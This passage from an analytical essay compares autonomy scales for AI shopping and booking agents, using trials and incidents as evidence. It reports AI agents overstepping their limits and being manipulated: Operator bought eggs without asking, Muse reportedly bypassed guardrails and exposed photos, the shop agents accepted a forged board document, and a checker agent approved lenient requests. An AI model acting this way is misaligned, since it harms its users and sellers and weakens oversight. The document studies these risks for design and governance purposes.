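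Even when an agent is able to make a purchase and has its user's permission, the seller can refuse it. In the week that OpenAI launched its wallet, United Airlines announced that it would block agents from booking tickets. Steele adds that the policy also restricts indirect access through travel agencies and aggregators, so a dot couldn't get around it by using a comparison site. Amazon blocks agents from buying on its site, and acted against Muse almost immediately. Other sites may block agents by accident, and Constantin notes that fraud systems can decline or cancel a legitimate purchase.

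### Shops run by agents

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, have tried removing the approval step. In spring 2025 they had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the agent chose what to stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves and, without the agent's knowledge, stood in for its wholesalers.

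The agent's shop started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the idea in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. It also gave discount codes to people who asked politely. When someone pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, the agent agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

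A spending limit would have stopped few of these errors, because each transaction was small and within the agent's authority. The losses came from poor judgement repeated over weeks, which a person checking one sale at a time might also have missed.

Anthropic ran a second phase later in 2025, with newer models and better tools, and opened more shops, including in New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to requiring the agent to look up prices and delivery times before it answered a customer's request. It gives less credit to a second agent, Seymour Cash, which served as chief executive and was supposed to keep the first one disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it increased refunds and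 store credits, which also lose money.

That result is a reason to be cautious about using one model to approve another's actions. The two agents ran on similar models and were open to the same kinds of persuasion. Sentinel may do better because it has a narrower job than a chief executive and Meta keeps it apart from Muse on the same machine. Still, a separate checker helps most when it fails in different circumstances from the agent it checks.

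Customers outside Anthropic were harder on the agent. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025) describes what happened when the *Wall Street Journal* installed a version of the shop in its newsroom. Reporters talked the agent into cutting its prices to zero. It also bought a live fish and a PlayStation 5, the latter supposedly for marketing, and ended more than $1,000 in the red. After a second agent, Seymour Cash, was brought in to restore order, a reporter produced a forged document in which the company's board suspended Seymour Cash's powers, and both agents accepted it.

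The agents judged whether someone had authority by how a document was worded, so a signed mandate would have been more reliable here. It would not have prevented the PlayStation purchase, which the agent had the authority to make.

In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic tested agents in a market instead of a single shop. For a week in December 2025, 69 employees each had a Claude agent and a budget of $100. The agent interviewed its owner about what to sell, what to buy and at what prices, then negotiated with the other agents on Slack without checking back. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one for a snowboard of the same model the buyer already owned. The owners exchanged the real goods afterwards.

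Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people had a stronger model than others, though all the agents had the same permissions and were equally unsupervised. The stronger model got better prices on average, both as buyer and as seller, but the people with the weaker one didn't notice that they were doing worse. This suggests that users of Muse or Dots can't easily judge from their own satisfaction whether an agent shops well.

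| Trial | What the agent could do alone | Result | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Choose stock, set prices, give discounts | A loss of over $200 in about a month | Giving in to customers |
| Project Vend, second phase | The same in several shops, with a second agent as manager | Few loss-making weeks | Approving refunds and credits too readily |
| *Wall Street Journal* newsroom | Run the shop with reporters as customers | More than $1,000 in the red | Believing false claims of authority |
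| Project Deal | Negotiate and close deals for one person | 186 deals worth just over $4,000 | Buying something the owner already had |

Except in the newsroom, most customers in these trials were Anthropic employees, who knew they were dealing with an AI and often enjoyed testing it. Ordinary shoppers might not try as hard to get free snacks, though fraudsters would try harder.

### An insurer that keeps the last step

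Businesses can automate nearly every step before a payment and have a person decide whether to make it. Allianz, a German insurer, does this in Australia with a system called Project Nemo, introduced in July 2025. It handles claims of up to A$500 for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. Seven agents divide the work. Among other things, they check that the policy covers the loss, compare the claim with weather data, look for signs of fraud and calculate the payout. Another agent summarizes the case for a member of staff, who decides whether to pay. Allianz reports that the agents finish in under five minutes and that the time to process and settle these claims has fallen by 80%.

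This human step resembles the approval screen in ChatGPT Wallet, but the claims handler has more to judge by. The handler sees many similar cases, has a summary of the checks and can compare the result with a written policy. Someone approving a trip to Lisbon sees one basket and has only their own sense of what they wanted. The claims are also small, so a wrong decision costs Allianz at most a few hundred dollars. Reviewers would have to do much more if the system handled house fires.

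If the agents can prepare a file in five minutes, the human reviewer soon becomes the slowest part of the process. This also gives the company a reason to shorten the review, or to drop it for the simplest claims. Forestell expects shoppers to be tempted to shorten or skip their own reviews too.

### Unwanted purchases

Agents have made unwanted purchases on live websites, though the well-documented cases are few and small. In February 2025 Fowler, a columnist at the *Washington Post*, asked Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, to find the cheapest eggs available for delivery. Operator bought a dozen through Instacart, a grocery delivery service, for $31.43 including fees and a tip. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator should have asked for confirmation before buying.

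Operator's approval step depended largely on the model to recognise when a purchase needed approval. ChatGPT Wallet places the step outside the model, because the card network issues no token until the user has approved. A dot that failed to ask could not pay through the wallet. It could still take an unwanted action in an account where the user has chosen "Always allow", or on a site that already holds the user's card.

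Sellers can also receive orders they don't want. In early 2026, owners of small online shops complained about Buy for Me, an Amazon feature that uses an agent to buy from other companies' websites for Amazon's customers. CNBC reported that some of the owners had never agreed to take part, and that they received orders for products that were out of stock or that they didn't sell. Amazon's customers had approved the purchases and presumably wanted the goods, but their approval didn't protect the shops.

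For *Scamlexity* (2025), the security company Guardio built a fake Walmart shop and told Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to buy an Apple Watch there. In several runs, Comet filled in the stored address and card details and completed the checkout without asking. In others, it treated the site as suspicious or left the last step to the user. Nobody lost money, since Guardio owned the shop. The test shows that such a fraud can work against a real product, but not how often shoppers would encounter one, because Guardio sent Comet straight to the fake site.

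TechCentral writes that Meta released Muse over internal objections, after staff reported that it had bypassed guardrails and exposed users' photos. These accounts of real behaviour bear on whether Muse respects its limits, but they aren't evidence that it has bought anything without permission, so they should be counted separately from unauthorised purchases.

Small losses may also go unreported. A $31 box of eggs became news because a columnist bought it by accident, but most people would probably complain to the shop or keep the eggs. The Competition and Markets Authority's *CMA statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) recommends checking how much an agent can do without asking, and notes that users can start with the most limited mode.

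## Scales that rank autonomy by what is left for the human

Long before machines could book flights, engineers were ranking them by how much they did without human approval. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The operator may see little and have to wait for signals, so it helps if the computer does part of the job itself. Sheridan and Verplank set out ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision.

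Later writers mostly take the wording of the levels from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. This table paraphrases it and applies it to the choice of a hotel:

| Level | What the computer does | The hotel in Lisbon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The user finds and books a room alone |
| 2 | Offers all the options | It lists every free room |
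| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It shows three rooms |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends a room, and the user books it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It books after the user taps "yes" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It books at 6 p.m. unless the user objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It books and sends the receipt |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It books, and the user has to ask about it |
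| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It books, and may or may not mention it |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It books whatever the user says |

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what the agent does when the user doesn't answer. If the user falls asleep before replying, a level 5 agent books nothing, while a level 6 agent books the room, perhaps on non-refundable terms. Many later scales have no separate category for a veto. Lassiter and Bent compare several scales, including one that does have such a category, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In the OECD scale, "human-in-the-loop" systems act only if a person approves, and "human-on-the-loop" systems act unless a person stops them.

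From level 7 upwards, the computer acts first, and the levels differ mainly in what the person finds out. When an agent books a room, the person may still be able to cancel it for free if they get a receipt at once, but may be too late if they first see the charge on a bank statement.

The ten levels describe a single decision, but a purchase also involves other kinds of work. Parasuraman and colleagues rate four functions separately, each from fully manual to fully automatic: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Separate ratings show differences that a single number would hide. The fare-finder, which searches and compares but buys nothing, would rate high on the first two functions and at the bottom on the last. The scripted booker would rate high on the last because it pays without asking, but its only real decision is which of ten hotels to take.

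Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing it. A user who leaves the search to an agent no longer compares fares, but has to judge the agent's selection without having seen the alternatives. They advise designers to choose the level of automation for each function mainly by its effect on the people involved, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. By these criteria, an agent could reasonably search alone but stop before making a non-refundable payment.

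### Driving levels and the duty to take over

The most familiar scale of this kind covers cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes it as J3016 and last revised it in 2021. It has six levels:

- *Level 0:* the driver does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking.
- *Level 1:* the car either steers or controls its speed.
- *Level 2:* the car does both, but the driver has to keep watching the road.
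- *Level 3:* in certain conditions the car drives and watches the road. The driver can look away but has to take over on request.
- *Level 4:* in certain conditions the car needs nobody to take over.
- *Level 5:* the car needs nobody to take over wherever a person could drive.

A car at level 2 and a car at level 3 can make exactly the same movements, but the levels differ in who has to watch the road. J3016 therefore assigns duties as much as it ranks technology, which makes it useful to lawmakers, who need to know who was responsible when something went wrong. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, cites J3016 as proof that such levels can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice.

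Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted J3016 for AI agents in 2025. In Lassiter and Bent's summary of that adaptation, an agent at the third level does most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. At the fourth level, it does everything by itself in certain circumstances, and a person oversees it in all others. A purchase under a signed mandate looks like the fourth level, because the €600 cap and the list of approved items define the circumstances in which the agent can act alone.

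The comparison with cars fails when the system needs a human to take over. A shopping agent can stop and wait for approval far more often than a car can, because a shopper who misses the request usually just misses out on the fare, while a driver who misses a request to take the wheel may crash within seconds. The exception is a half-booked trip, where the agent has paid for the flight and the last hotel room is about to sell out.

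### From operator to observer

Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user. They also specify the controls that an agent must offer at each one:

| Level | The user's role | Controls | Examples in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user makes the plan, and starts or approves every action | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent can hand work to each other and see the same record of progress | OpenAI's Operator |
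| 3 | Consultant | The user can give detailed feedback as well as approval | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks before consequential actions, on conditions the user can change | Devin, Manus |
| 5 | Observer | The user has an emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

The two examples at level 5 are research systems: Voyager plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist writes research papers.

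To show that the level is a design decision, Feng and colleagues imagine an agent handling the same request at all five levels, with the same model, tools and computer each time. Their request is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, but the Lisbon trip works just as well. In the trip example, the agent runs on the same model at every level and has a flight search, a hotel search, a browser and the user's stored card.

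At level 1 the user directs the work. To book a trip, for example, they decide to start with flights and open an airline's site. The agent could have planned the whole trip, but it only suggests some dates and compares fares when the user clicks a button. The user chooses between a hotel by the river and one near the station, because an agent at this level leaves matters of taste to them. Once they have picked a flight and a hotel, the agent fills in the forms and pays when told to.

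At level 2 the user and the agent split the work. The agent drafts a plan, and the user deletes travel insurance from it and offers to find the hotel, because a friend has recommended a neighbourhood. The agent looks for flights while the user looks for hotels, and both add what they find to a shared list. If the user sees the agent about to choose an airport two hours from home, they can take over the browser and finish the search themselves.

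A level 3 agent does nearly everything itself but asks about things only the user knows, such as whether a 6 a.m. departure is acceptable or whether they would prefer a central room or a larger one. The user answers in messages and can pause the agent or have it redo a step, but may not be able to take over the browser or edit the basket directly.

At level 4, the user specifies in advance which actions need approval, such as logging in and paying. The agent displays its plan without waiting for comments. For a trip, it might pick flights for €410 and a room for €170, then ask the user to approve the €580 total. If the user refuses, it offers another combination. The user is asked to accept or reject something the agent has already chosen, whereas a level 3 agent would have asked what the user wanted from a hotel.

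At level 5 the agent buys the trip, and the user can read a log of its actions or switch it off but can't redirect it. Suppose a bag fee brings the total to €615, which is €15 over a firm cap. The agent can't ask for more money, so it must drop the bag or find a cheaper room. If the bank requires the cardholder to confirm the payment in an app, the agent has to find another way to pay or give up. The developer alone can't put a purchase at level 5, because the bank and the seller also have to allow it.

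The best level depends on the task as well as the agent. Feng and colleagues recommend level 1 for work where mistakes are costly and the user is an expert, and level 4 for large numbers of low-stakes decisions. Level 2 suits people who would rather do part of the task themselves, such as those who enjoy planning a holiday. Level 5 can make sense where users would only make the result worse, perhaps because the material is too complex for them. Level 5 is hard to justify for a weekend away, since the user's preferences largely define a good result.

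### How far the designer decides

The Lisbon example supports the claim that autonomy is a design decision most clearly when the developer lowers it. A developer can take an agent that is able to book the whole trip and make it ask about everything. Raising autonomy is harder. A developer could remove the approval step from an agent that confuses arrival and departure dates, and the agent would then be more autonomous, but it would buy the wrong tickets. Feng and colleagues accept that ability can influence autonomy and claim only that it doesn't determine the level.

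The middle levels also require specific abilities. At level 3, the agent must judge which questions are worth the user's time. At level 4, it must recognise consequential actions that the user hasn't listed in advance, which Feng and colleagues count among the unsolved problems. An agent that can't tell refundable rooms from non-refundable ones, for example, can't reliably ask before booking a non-refundable one. A developer can decide that an agent should ask, but whether it asks at the right moment depends on the model or on fixed rules around it.

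Users also help decide an agent's level of autonomy. A level 4 agent must let its user change the conditions for approval, so the user can loosen them until hardly anything needs approval. In that case, the user has picked a level from a range the developer chose.

A more awkward problem is that the five levels combine how often the agent turns to the user with how much the user can intervene. These usually decrease together, but they don't have to. An agent might book a trip without asking a single question but let the user take over the browser at any moment. It would belong at level 5 if judged by its questions, but at level 2 if judged by its controls. OpenAI's Dots have a similar mixture. A user can pause a dot at any time, so even one with every approval step switched off would have more controls than level 5 allows.

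The levels are also coarse. A user who approves twenty payments one by one and a user who approves a single mandate covering the same twenty are both approvers at level 4, although the second user's agent does far more alone and asks again only if it hits a limit.

### The DRCF's levels and the agents sold since

The DRCF cites Feng and colleagues for its scale but names the levels after the machine's role. The lowest level, the *tool*, does what the user asks at that moment and has no memory or initiative. An *assistant* can plan a few steps and use approved tools such as a calendar, but leaves the user to carry out what it proposes. An *operator* handles a limited job from start to finish once the user authorises it, such as submitting an expense claim or closing a help-desk ticket. A *collaborator* can start and coordinate work without constant prompting, within limits, but needs human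 approval for high-impact decisions. An *autonomous actor* makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help.

In March 2026 the DRCF placed most practical deployments at the assistant and operator levels. It called the collaborator level "mostly theoretical" and the autonomous actor level largely theoretical, but said more autonomous systems were emerging, often with approval steps or spending limits.

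Its view of the collaborator went out of date within about six months, when Muse and Dots came out. In OpenAI's example, a dot spots a cheaper television and asks before it requests a refund, which matches the regulators' description of a collaborator almost phrase by phrase. People can now buy such an agent, though the example comes from the seller and shows what the product is for, not how well it works. Instinct is harder to place without a clear rule on approval, but users mostly text or call it with a job to do, which suggests an operator.

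The description of the top level has proved more accurate. The agent that ran Anthropic's office shop made decisions and managed money, so it met two of the three conditions a year before the regulators wrote. But it didn't improve itself, as its later gains came from changes Anthropic made. It was also an experiment, not a product for sale. Consumer agents are further from the top level because by default they leave spending decisions to the user.

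### Levels that ability unlocks

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Fiedel and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, connect autonomy to ability more closely. Their main subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work, and they rank it by comparison with people. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and an "exceptional" one the 99th. Beside this they put a scale of autonomy with six levels:

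- *Level 0, no AI:* the human does everything.
- *Level 1, AI as a tool:* the human controls the task and automates minor parts of it, for example with a search engine.
- *Level 2, AI as a consultant:* the AI plays a substantial part, but only when a human calls on it, as when a model summarises documents.
- *Level 3, AI as a collaborator:* human and AI work together as equals.
- *Level 4, AI as an expert:* the AI leads, and the human gives guidance or does some of the subtasks.
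- *Level 5, AI as an agent:* the AI is fully autonomous.

For each level above the bottom one, Morris and colleagues predict how capable a system must be before people can use it successfully at that level. They expect level 4 to become likely with expert AGI, and level 5 with exceptional AGI or stronger. Each level also introduces new risks, from over-reliance at level 1 to misalignment and concentrated power at level 5.

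A better model makes a higher level of autonomy possible but does not necessarily make it the right choice. Morris and colleagues point out that people may still want an ordinary car for a driving lesson after fully self-driving cars become common, and that a developer may choose different levels for the same AI in different circumstances. Despite using the word "unlock", they agree with Feng and colleagues that designers choose the level, and they add a claim about which choices will work.

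That claim needs qualifying for narrow tasks. A bank's standing order pays the rent every month without anyone's involvement, though it can only send a fixed sum on a fixed date. On this scale it would presumably count as level 0, where the human does everything. The scale covers ways of working with AI, so a standing order arguably falls outside it, but the example shows that autonomy itself requires very little ability. Getting a good result autonomously does require ability, for example when the fare has changed and the first hotel is full. Morris and colleagues allow for something similar when they write that a general system may be ready for more autonomy in the tasks it does best.

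The scale's example of level 5 is the autonomous AI personal assistant, which its table lists as "not yet unlocked". Muse and Dots are AI personal assistants, but on default settings they come closer to level 4, because they lead the work and the user approves purchases.

The two scales also define "fully autonomous" differently. Morris and colleagues assume that a level 5 AI can work without continuous oversight and knows when to consult a human, whereas Feng and colleagues' level 5 agent has no way to consult anyone. An agent that books hundreds of trips alone and correctly asks a person about the one trip where the visa is in doubt would be at the top of the first scale but at level 4 of the second.

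### One agent on three scales

Take the Lisbon agent on settings like those of a dot. The user asks for the trip, and the agent searches, chooses, fills the basket and waits for approval before it pays. It gets a different rank depending on the scale:

| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user is ... | DRCF: the machine is ... | Morris and colleagues: the AI is ... |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | absent |
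| 1 | an operator | a tool | a tool |
| 2 | a collaborator | an assistant | a consultant |
| 3 | a consultant | an operator | a collaborator |
| 4 | an approver | a collaborator | an expert |
| 5 | an observer | an autonomous actor | an agent |
| Rank of the Lisbon agent | 4 | 3 | 4, or possibly 2 |

The agent is easiest to place on Feng and colleagues' scale, because after making the request the user only approves. On the DRCF's scale, the agent is an operator because it handles a limited job that someone gave it. It would be a collaborator if it had proposed the trip itself. Its place on the third scale is less clear. It acts only when a human calls on it, which fits level 2, but it then leads, which fits level 4. Level 4 seems the better fit because the agent makes nearly every choice.

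The ranks differ because different changes raise an agent's level on each scale. If the agent starts to remember its user's tastes between trips, that counts towards a higher level on the DRCF's scale, which considers memory. It makes no difference on Feng and colleagues' scale unless the agent then asks fewer questions. A better model alone changes nothing on that scale either, though for Morris and colleagues it may make a higher level workable. Removing the approval step would move the agent towards the top of both of those scales. It might not change the agent's level on the DRCF's scale, where an operator already finishes its job once the user has authorised it, and approval for high-impact decisions appears only in the description of the level above.

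Lassiter and Bent sort the scales by whose role they describe. Feng and colleagues rank the user's role, and Morris and colleagues rank the AI's role towards the user. This difference explains why the scales use the same words differently. "Operator" is the lowest level for Feng and colleagues because the user drives and the agent follows, while the DRCF puts it in the middle because the operator is the machine, which runs the job. The "consultant" is the AI on one scale and the human on another. Even "collaborator", which fits either party, is level 2, 3 or 4 depending on the scale.

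OpenAI added to the confusion by selling an agent called Operator. Feng and colleagues explain in a footnote that it belongs at their level 2, where the user is a collaborator, rather than at their operator level. By the DRCF's description, it could well be an operator. A company that advertises an "operator-level agent" could therefore mean one that waits for every instruction or one that completes the whole job, so buyers should ask which it means.

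### Different levels for different actions

One objection to all three scales is that an agent rarely stays at one level. A dot may search for flights all night without involving anyone, ask before it pays, and label emails under an "Always allow" setting. Calling the whole product a level 4 agent is misleading if only one of these three actions involves an approver.

One reply is to rank actions instead of agents. Parasuraman and colleagues did roughly this when they rated four functions separately. SAE does it for cars by giving a level to the feature in use, so the same car can be at level 2 on one road and level 3 on another. For the Lisbon trip, a user would see that the agent searches and chooses without them but needs their approval to pay. Separate ratings are more informative than a single digit, but they make products harder to compare, since two agents' long lists of ratings may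 differ in a dozen places.

An average would be shorter but nearly useless. Suppose an agent takes 40 actions, of which 39 are searches at level 5 and one is a payment at level 4. The average is (39 × 5 + 4) ÷ 40 = 4.975. If the developer removes the approval step, the average rises by only 0.025, to 5, even though this is the change that matters most to the user. An average also assumes that the step from level 1 to level 2 is as large as the step from level 4 to level 5, and nothing in the scales justifies that.

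The other approach is to treat the level as the most that an agent may do without its user. Feng and colleagues take this approach in proposing autonomy certificates, which would state the maximum level for an agent with given tools in a given environment. It also suits the purpose of *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which adopts their five levels and requires stricter governance at the higher ones. A company assessing how much could go wrong should consider the least supervised thing an agent can do, even if the agent seldom does it.

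A single ceiling over all actions is too crude, because almost every agent does something unsupervised. A fare-finder that runs overnight would rank as high as an agent that empties the user's bank account. The ceiling becomes useful once it applies to a named action, as in "never above level 4 for payments". Someone then has to decide which actions to name. Paying is an easy choice, but it's less obvious whether to include accepting a hotel's cancellation terms or giving a passport number to an unfamiliar airline.

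A limit on an agent's autonomy also has to hold when the agent makes a mistake. Feng and colleagues base an agent's level on what its designers intended, so OpenAI's Operator did not change level when it bought eggs without asking. But the purchase shows that an agent can exceed its level when the limit depends on the model's own judgement. A limit set outside the model, like the one in ChatGPT Wallet, is harder to exceed.

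## What a single level leaves out: ability, permission, reach and reversibility

Two agents might never ask their user anything, one adding reminders to a calendar and the other buying non-refundable flights when it finds a fare it expects the user to want. Both would be at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, because the user can only watch them or switch them off. But a mistaken reminder would waste only a few seconds, while the user could lose €410 on a mistaken flight. The level accurately reflects that neither agent involves its user, but anyone deciding whether to install one also needs to know how much it can affect and whether anyone can undo its mistakes.

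### Four dimensions instead of one

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate agents on four scales, each from 0 to 5. An agent's four ratings make up its profile. This is a plausible one for the Lisbon agent when it asks before paying:

| Dimension | Low end | High end | Lisbon agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.1: automates a single task | A.5: does everything without oversight | A.3: does most of the work, but needs input for critical decisions |
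| Efficacy | E.0: can only observe | E.5: has comprehensive control over a physical environment | E.3: can make lasting changes, mostly through online services |
| Goal complexity | GC.1: pursues one goal directly | GC.5: generates its own goals without limit | GC.4: has to match dates and share one budget between flight and hotel |
| Generality | G.1: masters one task, such as a single game | G.5: can do every cognitive task people can | G.3: works in several different domains |

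Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the same four ratings to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, also gets A.3 for autonomy, but its efficacy is only E.1 because it can't affect anything except the game.

Efficacy combines two rankings. An agent's impact can be constrained (1), intermediate (2) or comprehensive (3), and its environment can be simulated (1), mediated by people (2) or physical (3). For any agent that can act at all, the efficacy score in the published matrix equals the sum of the two numbers minus one. An agent with intermediate impact in a mediated environment gets 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, and so does one with constrained impact in a physical environment. The matrix is a rough guide, and its designers say the weights may need adjusting.

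Online payments fit the matrix badly. In a mediated environment, a person has to turn the agent's output into an effect, and in a physical one, the agent handles tangible objects. A card payment involves neither, so the Lisbon agent's E.3 rating is based on an analogy with Claude's. The reminder agent would probably get E.2, only one step lower. A refundable ticket would produce the same profile as a non-refundable one, though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest in a note that reversibility could be added as a dimension.

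A profile still shows the effect of a change better than a single level does. If the developer removes the payment tool, efficacy falls and the other ratings can stay the same. If the developer limits the agent to booking travel, its generality falls, but it can spend just as much.

Another weakness of the autonomy scale is that it doesn't show whether an agent is limited by ability or by permission. An agent may be at A.3 because it can't finish a purchase without help, or because its settings prevent it from trying. A better model might remove the first limit but wouldn't change the second.

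### What an agent can do and what it may do

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) give ability and permission separate scales, which they developed for use at ExxonMobil. They compare agents to employees, who may be able to do something but still need approval for it.

Their capability levels run from C1, for a model that recognises patterns, to C5, for a system that can run entire operations. A C3 agent completes tasks that people define, and a C4 agent can plan and finish open-ended work from a goal. The allowed autonomy levels are about the human's part (and their labels, A1 to A5, have nothing to do with A.1 to A.5 above):

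| Allowed level | What the human does | The Lisbon trip |
|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Calls the agent for one small task at a time | The user asks for a fare comparison and does the rest |
| A2, "instructions on" | Asks for advice and acts on it | The agent recommends a trip, and the user books it |
| A3, "eyes on" | Supervises | The agent reserves a refundable room but asks before buying a non-refundable ticket |
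| A4, "mind on" | Sets goals and limits in advance | The agent buys the trip under a €600 mandate |
| A5, "mind off" | Sets policies | The agent runs a company's travel bookings under its travel policy |

An organisation first assesses the system's capability, which limits the level it can be allowed. A C4 system, for example, can be allowed A4 at most. The organisation then considers the possible harm, whether people can reverse the system's actions, who is accountable and what safeguards exist. If the risk is unacceptable, the organisation chooses a lower level, and if even A1 is too risky, the system needs a redesign.

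ExxonMobil kept two of its own systems one level below what they were capable of. The first, which finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, is capable of C4 but runs at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The second, which helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year, is capable of C3 but only gives advice, partly because nobody can correct a wrong equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

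Under A3, an agent can act without approval if its actions are reversible or if safeguards limit the harm. Of the two agents from the start of this section, the reminder agent could therefore qualify for A3, while the flight buyer would need A4.

The capability ceiling is harder to defend. Under it, even a standing order for rent could not go above A1, although nobody needs to supervise such a payment. Zheng and colleagues themselves write that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tightly constrained scope. Their ceiling makes more sense for open-ended work, where an agent has to handle unexpected situations.

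### When a refund is not an undo

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes five criteria for deciding how far to automate an action. It calls reversibility the most important because it "converts an error into a cost". The other four are the severity of a mistake, the time available for review, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker can influence the inputs.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, divide reversibility into five classes and suggest a default policy for each. The Lisbon examples show how the classes might apply:

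| Class | What recovery takes | Default policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act | Search for fares |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a saved earlier state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify | Add the trip to a private calendar |
| R2, compensable | A known step, at a limited and knowable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Hold a room that costs €20 to cancel |
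| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Buy a fare that the airline refunds only on appeal |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Never act autonomously | Buy a non-refundable ticket |

A user can still explicitly authorise an R4 action. The label only rules out the agent taking it by itself.

Other schemes are stricter about money. *Revisable by Design* (2026) lists a settled financial transaction as irreversible, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) classifies moving funds the same way. A refund is a new payment that depends on the seller, so it doesn't reverse the original one. But a shopper who gets €170 back within a day has lost very little, so it seems reasonable to treat a reliable refund differently from no refund.

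Even a successful undo can cause damage. Waghmare and Sufi had software edit a file, made a later legitimate edit, and then restored the saved original. Restoring it erased the later edit every time. Similarly, if a friend buys a seat on the same flight before the user notices the agent's mistake, cancelling gets the user's money back but leaves the friend travelling alone.

Waghmare and Sufi are even stricter about disclosure. Deliberately sending content to an outsider counts as R4 even if the sender can delete it, because the recipient may already have read it. This puts a reminder emailed to a client in the same class as a lost €410. A strict reader might even put every hotel booking in R4, since the agent has to send the guest's name. The classes therefore need a separate measure of severity, and Waghmare and Sufi don't present reversibility as a substitute for one.

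They also found the classes hard to apply consistently. Sufi, with help from an AI system, rated 148 tools already classified in the pair's draft registry. These ratings matched the registry's for only 75 tools and were higher for 67. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could reverse it.

### Turning twelve scores into a tier

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* combines autonomy with eleven other dimensions, each scored from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk). Tier 3, the highest, applies if any score is 3 or the agent is at Feng and colleagues' level 5. Tier 2 applies if the highest score is 2 or the average is at least 1.5. Tier 1 requires every score to be 1.

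Here is one way to score the reminder agent, the Lisbon agent with refundable bookings and an approval step, and the agent that buys non-refundable flights unasked:

| Dimension | Reminders, level 5 | Lisbon trip, level 4 | Flights unasked, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Scope of decisions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dependence between actions | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Authority to act | 2 | 2 | 3 |
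| Reach into other systems | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Number of people affected | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Memory | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Control over other agents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitivity of data | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Risk from combining data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Routes by which data can leave | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| Average | 1.42 | 1.83 | 2.08 |
| Tier | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The individual scores distinguish the three agents well, but the tier does not, because all three end up in the highest one. The reminder agent is there because of its autonomy. The Lisbon agent is there because it uses outside systems and sends data to them, even though it asks before it pays.

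The average score never affects the tier. An average of 1.5 without any 3s requires at least one score of 2, which already puts the agent in Tier 2. Except for the level 5 rule, the tier is the highest score. ARC also allows levels 3 and 4 to raise the tier in borderline cases, but the rule as written doesn't produce any.

The framework's example of a commerce agent is in Tier 2, with a total score of 15. It gets 1 for reversibility and only 1 for authority to act, although the rubric gives 3 for full authority to execute transactions. Those two scores would be a better fit for an agent that recommends purchases than for one that makes them.

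ARC emphasizes the highest score so that many low risks don't hide a serious one. That is sensible for deciding which systems to examine more closely, but a company with fifty agents in Tier 3 would still have to read the individual scores to decide where to start.

### The case against full autonomy

These frameworks mostly ask how much autonomy suits a particular agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that developers should rule out the highest level altogether. Their argument has five steps:

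1. Language models make mistakes and behave inconsistently, and agents built on them inherit these faults.
2. As people hand over more control, mistakes become actions and carry over from one step to the next.
3. Risks to accuracy, privacy, safety and security therefore grow with autonomy. Misplaced trust adds to them, because people are less likely to question a system that is usually right.
4. Some benefits grow too, including convenience and efficiency, but full autonomy has no clear benefit of its own.
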